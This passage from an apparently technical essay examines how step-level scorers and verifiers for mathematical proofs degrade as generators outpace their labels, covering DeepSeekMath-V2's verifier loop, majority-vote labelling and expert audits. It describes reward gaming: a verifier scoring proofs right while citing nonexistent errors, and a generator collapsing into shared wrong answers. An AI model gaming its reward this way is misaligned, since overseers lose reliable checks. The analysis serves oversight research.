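A stronger generator may use methods that appear nowhere in the old data. If it proves an inequality by a technique the old generator never used, the old data contains no examples of that technique, whether sound or faulty. Training an adversary helps only as far as its base model and labelling method allow.

Even a scorer that is equally accurate on every step can wrongly reject long solutions more often than short ones. Suppose it rejects 1% of correct steps, independently of one another, and a solution passes only if every step does. The scorer then rejects about 10% of correct ten-step solutions but 87% of correct 200-step solutions. Stronger generators also often write longer reasoning that revisits and corrects earlier steps, and datasets that stop at the first error have no labels for these corrections.

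A larger judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. On the harder mathematics problems in Zhou and colleagues' study, the average of the judges' accuracy on correct solutions and their accuracy on incorrect ones levelled off at about 65%, even as the judges became better at solving problems. Many judges worked out their own answer and compared it with the one in the solution. On the harder problems, 39% of their rejections of correct solutions involved a mistake in the judge's own answer. Such a judge is least reliable on problems that the generator can solve but the judge cannot.

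The most serious gap comes from errors that labellers miss. A dataset can look broad because it has many solutions from a strong generator, yet contain no correctly labelled examples of that generator's most deceptive errors.

### Collecting again with each generator

Collecting new data whenever the generator changes removes the mismatch in principle, because the training pairs then come from the model that the scorer will judge. Frequent collection also keeps the error bound low. Even if no pair becomes more than about twice as common in each round, the density ratio can reach 30 after five rounds because the ratios multiply. If retraining brings the error back to 1% after each round, the bound before the next retraining is about 2% instead of 30%.

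But retraining can reduce the error only if the new labels are correct. Labelling must also keep up with training, which is hard when every round needs experts. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) phases out expert labelling. It trains a prover to write proofs and a verifier to score whole proofs instead of steps. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scores 0.

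The researchers started from 17,503 proof problems. A DeepSeek model wrote the first proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the verifier to write an analysis of a proof and predict the mathematicians' score. The reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the predicted and actual scores, so predicting 0.5 for a proof scored 0 earned 0.5.

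A verifier can earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the error it cites doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore asked experts to rate the analyses as well, and trained a second verifier, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. Multiplying the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average rating of the analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the predicted scores less accurate. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so part of the rise may come from analyses that it rates too highly.

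The prover gets 76% of its reward from the verifier's score for the proof and 24% from how well it assesses its own work. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the prover's analysis is sound and rates the proof as worthless, but nothing if the analysis rates it as perfect. This gives the prover an incentive to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes.

As the prover improves, its errors become harder for the verifier to find in a single attempt. Shao and colleagues use extra computation to label these proofs:

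1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, several meta-verifications check whether the problem is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. The remaining proofs go to experts, or the system discards them.

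The newly labelled proofs train the next verifier, which trains the next prover. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgements, but give no figures. Discarding unresolved proofs also leaves fewer examples where the verifier is least certain, which is often where they would be most useful.

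Repeated analysis works well for errors that the verifier finds occasionally. If each analysis has an independent 5% chance of finding an error, 64 analyses will find it at least once 96% of the time. If the verifier can't recognise an error at all, 64 analyses do no better than one, and the proof scores 1. Suppose half of all proofs are sound, and the verifier can never find the error in a tenth of the flawed ones. Then even with unlimited analyses, only 91% of the proofs that score 1 are sound.

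Experts judged that the finished system had fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. Its proofs for the problems it solved had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. This is good evidence that the loop can produce a useful verifier for proofs well beyond its starting point. But experts graded only the highest-scoring proofs, so the results don't show how many faulty proofs the verifier accepted during training. Shao and colleagues also don't report how the first verifier would have scored the last prover's work, a comparison that would show how much of the improvement required new data.

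### Labels without known answers

Step scorers can also learn without reference answers. Rahman and colleagues had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. A 14-billion-parameter scorer trained on these labels had an F1 of 67.5 on ProcessBench. With labels from a single check, the F1 was 63.9, or 66.4 if Qwen3-32B was also given the right answer. The researchers suggest that a known answer can mislead the labeller, so that it marks faulty steps as correct in solutions with right answers and sound steps as incorrect in solutions with wrong ones.

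The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the automatic labels. The majority vote matched their labels on 89% of steps, and a single check matched them on 76%. If the checks made independent mistakes at the same rate on every step, a vote among 16 would be right about 99% of the time. The checks therefore share many mistakes, although some disagreements could be the researchers' own errors.

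Voting makes such shared mistakes worse. If each check has only a 30% chance of judging a deceptive step correctly, a majority of 16 independent checks is right about 5% of the time, with ties broken at random. Voting therefore helps only where the labeller is usually right, and a stronger generator may well make errors that the labeller usually misjudges.

Most of these experiments used a labeller stronger than the generator, which had 14 billion parameters. When Rahman and colleagues used the generator itself as the labeller, the majority vote still raised F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. A labeller can therefore be useful without being stronger than the generator. They did not test a clearly weaker labeller, which is the only kind available once the generator is stronger than every available judge.

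Their reinforcement learning results include another collapse, caused by rewarding a generator for agreeing with its own majority answer. At first this worked about as well as rewarding it for matching known answers, but after 150 training steps the generator had learned to give identical wrong answers. Scorers trained on a fixed set of majority-vote labels didn't collapse in this way. A loop that keeps relabelling and retraining falls between these two cases, so it needs an outside check.

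Gadetsky and colleagues place a plus or minus sign after each step and use a language model, with no separate labeller, to estimate how probable each sign is. Suppose that for a five-step solution the model gives "plus" a probability of 0.4 after step 4 and 0.9 after every other step. The score for a first error at step 4 is the logarithm of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 (about 0.44). The score for a solution without errors is the logarithm of about 0.26, so the method favours placing the first error at step 4.

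The method scores several solutions together to make these judgements more reliable, using earlier solutions and their proposed signs as examples for later ones. The researchers then train a scorer to propose error positions with high joint scores. F1 averaged about 48 across ProcessBench's four sources, compared with 37 when the same model judged each solution separately. On problems from OlympiadBench, it rose from 29.4 to 42.7. When choosing among eight candidates, the scorer did as well as one trained on the same solutions with human labels.

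With this method, a team could train on a new generator's solutions as soon as they exist. But the training signal comes from the base model's existing judgements. Joint scoring can make those judgements more consistent, which evidently helps a great deal, but it adds no new information about an error that the model confidently rates as correct. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that the base model must already be able to judge correctness meaningfully.

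### Who checks the labels?

Even after the generator surpasses the labeller, a claim that a step is wrong is easier to check than a claim that a proof is right. If a verifier flags a division by zero in step 12, a less capable model, or a person who couldn't have found the error, can often confirm it. A claim that a proof has no errors gives them no specific step to check. Shao and colleagues use this difference, having found that reviewing a reported problem is easier than finding one. Their positive labels still depend on the verifier finding no problems.

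We should therefore expect positive labels to become unreliable before negative ones do. This is worse for coverage than the reverse, because giving positive labels to undetected errors teaches the scorer to accept the errors it was meant to learn to reject. A team could reduce the damage by leaving proofs unlabelled when they pass every check but use unfamiliar methods. The scorer would then learn less about those methods, including their correct uses.

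Human experts can't label everything either. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert work to label 200 solutions, even with official solutions to consult. At that rate, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would take about 190,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work for one person. New research problems have no official solutions, so checking attempts at them would probably take longer.

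Experts can audit a sample instead. If they examine 300 randomly chosen solutions with positive labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of faulty solutions is below 1%. At the same pace, this would take about 750 hours. But an audit measures only errors that experts can recognise, and a sample of 300 would probably miss a kind of error that occurs in one solution in 10,000. A team could also insert errors into some solutions to test whether the labelling system finds them, but a system that passes may still miss natural errors.

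If the reasoning can be translated into a formal language, a proof checker can determine whether it is valid without being as capable as the generator. Someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem and that the formal steps correspond to the written ones.

### Freezing a scorer and waiting

The most direct way to find out whether old data prepares a scorer for stronger models is to freeze the scorer and test it on each later generation of models. Before the new models appear, a team fixes the scorer's weights, its cut-off and the rule for combining step scores. The team then collects every generation's solutions to the same problems, and independent experts label them by the same standard.

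The results should give, for each model generation, the share of first errors the scorer locates and the share of correct solutions it passes. The problems have to be hard enough that even the latest model makes mistakes. Otherwise a decline across generations could come from harder problems instead of subtler errors, since a strong model's few remaining mistakes tend to be on the hardest problems. Using several model families would show whether the scorer fails on stronger reasoning or just on an unfamiliar style.

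A falling score could have causes other than missing data, so for each generation the team should also retrain a copy of the scorer on that generation's solutions, using the same base model and number of labels. If the retrained copy does much better than the frozen one, the old data was the problem. If both do equally badly, the base model may be too weak to follow the new reasoning, or the new labels may be wrong.

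The team would test targeted collection by freezing two scorers at the start, one trained on targeted data and the other on the same number of randomly chosen solutions from the same generator. Both will probably get worse as generators improve. If the first gets worse more slowly, targeted collection has prepared it for errors that the original generator seldom made. If it starts ahead but loses its lead within a generation or two, the method has mainly improved coverage of the original generator.

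Zhou and colleagues' study resembles this design because they kept each judge the same while changing the generators, but they used prompted judges and counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct. Pandit and colleagues' labels would suit a test of step scorers, but they cover only three generators from a single period. The Qwen scorer's drop on *Hard2Verify* can't replace the experiment, because other things changed besides the generators.

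Labelling would be the main expense. To detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of first errors the scorer locates, the team would need about 170 flawed solutions from each generation of models. If the latest model makes a mistake in only 5% of its solutions, experts would have to examine about 3,400 to find 170 flawed ones, which would take roughly 8,500 hours at *Hard2Verify*'s rate. Checking final answers first would greatly reduce those hours, but would leave out flawed solutions that reach the right answer.
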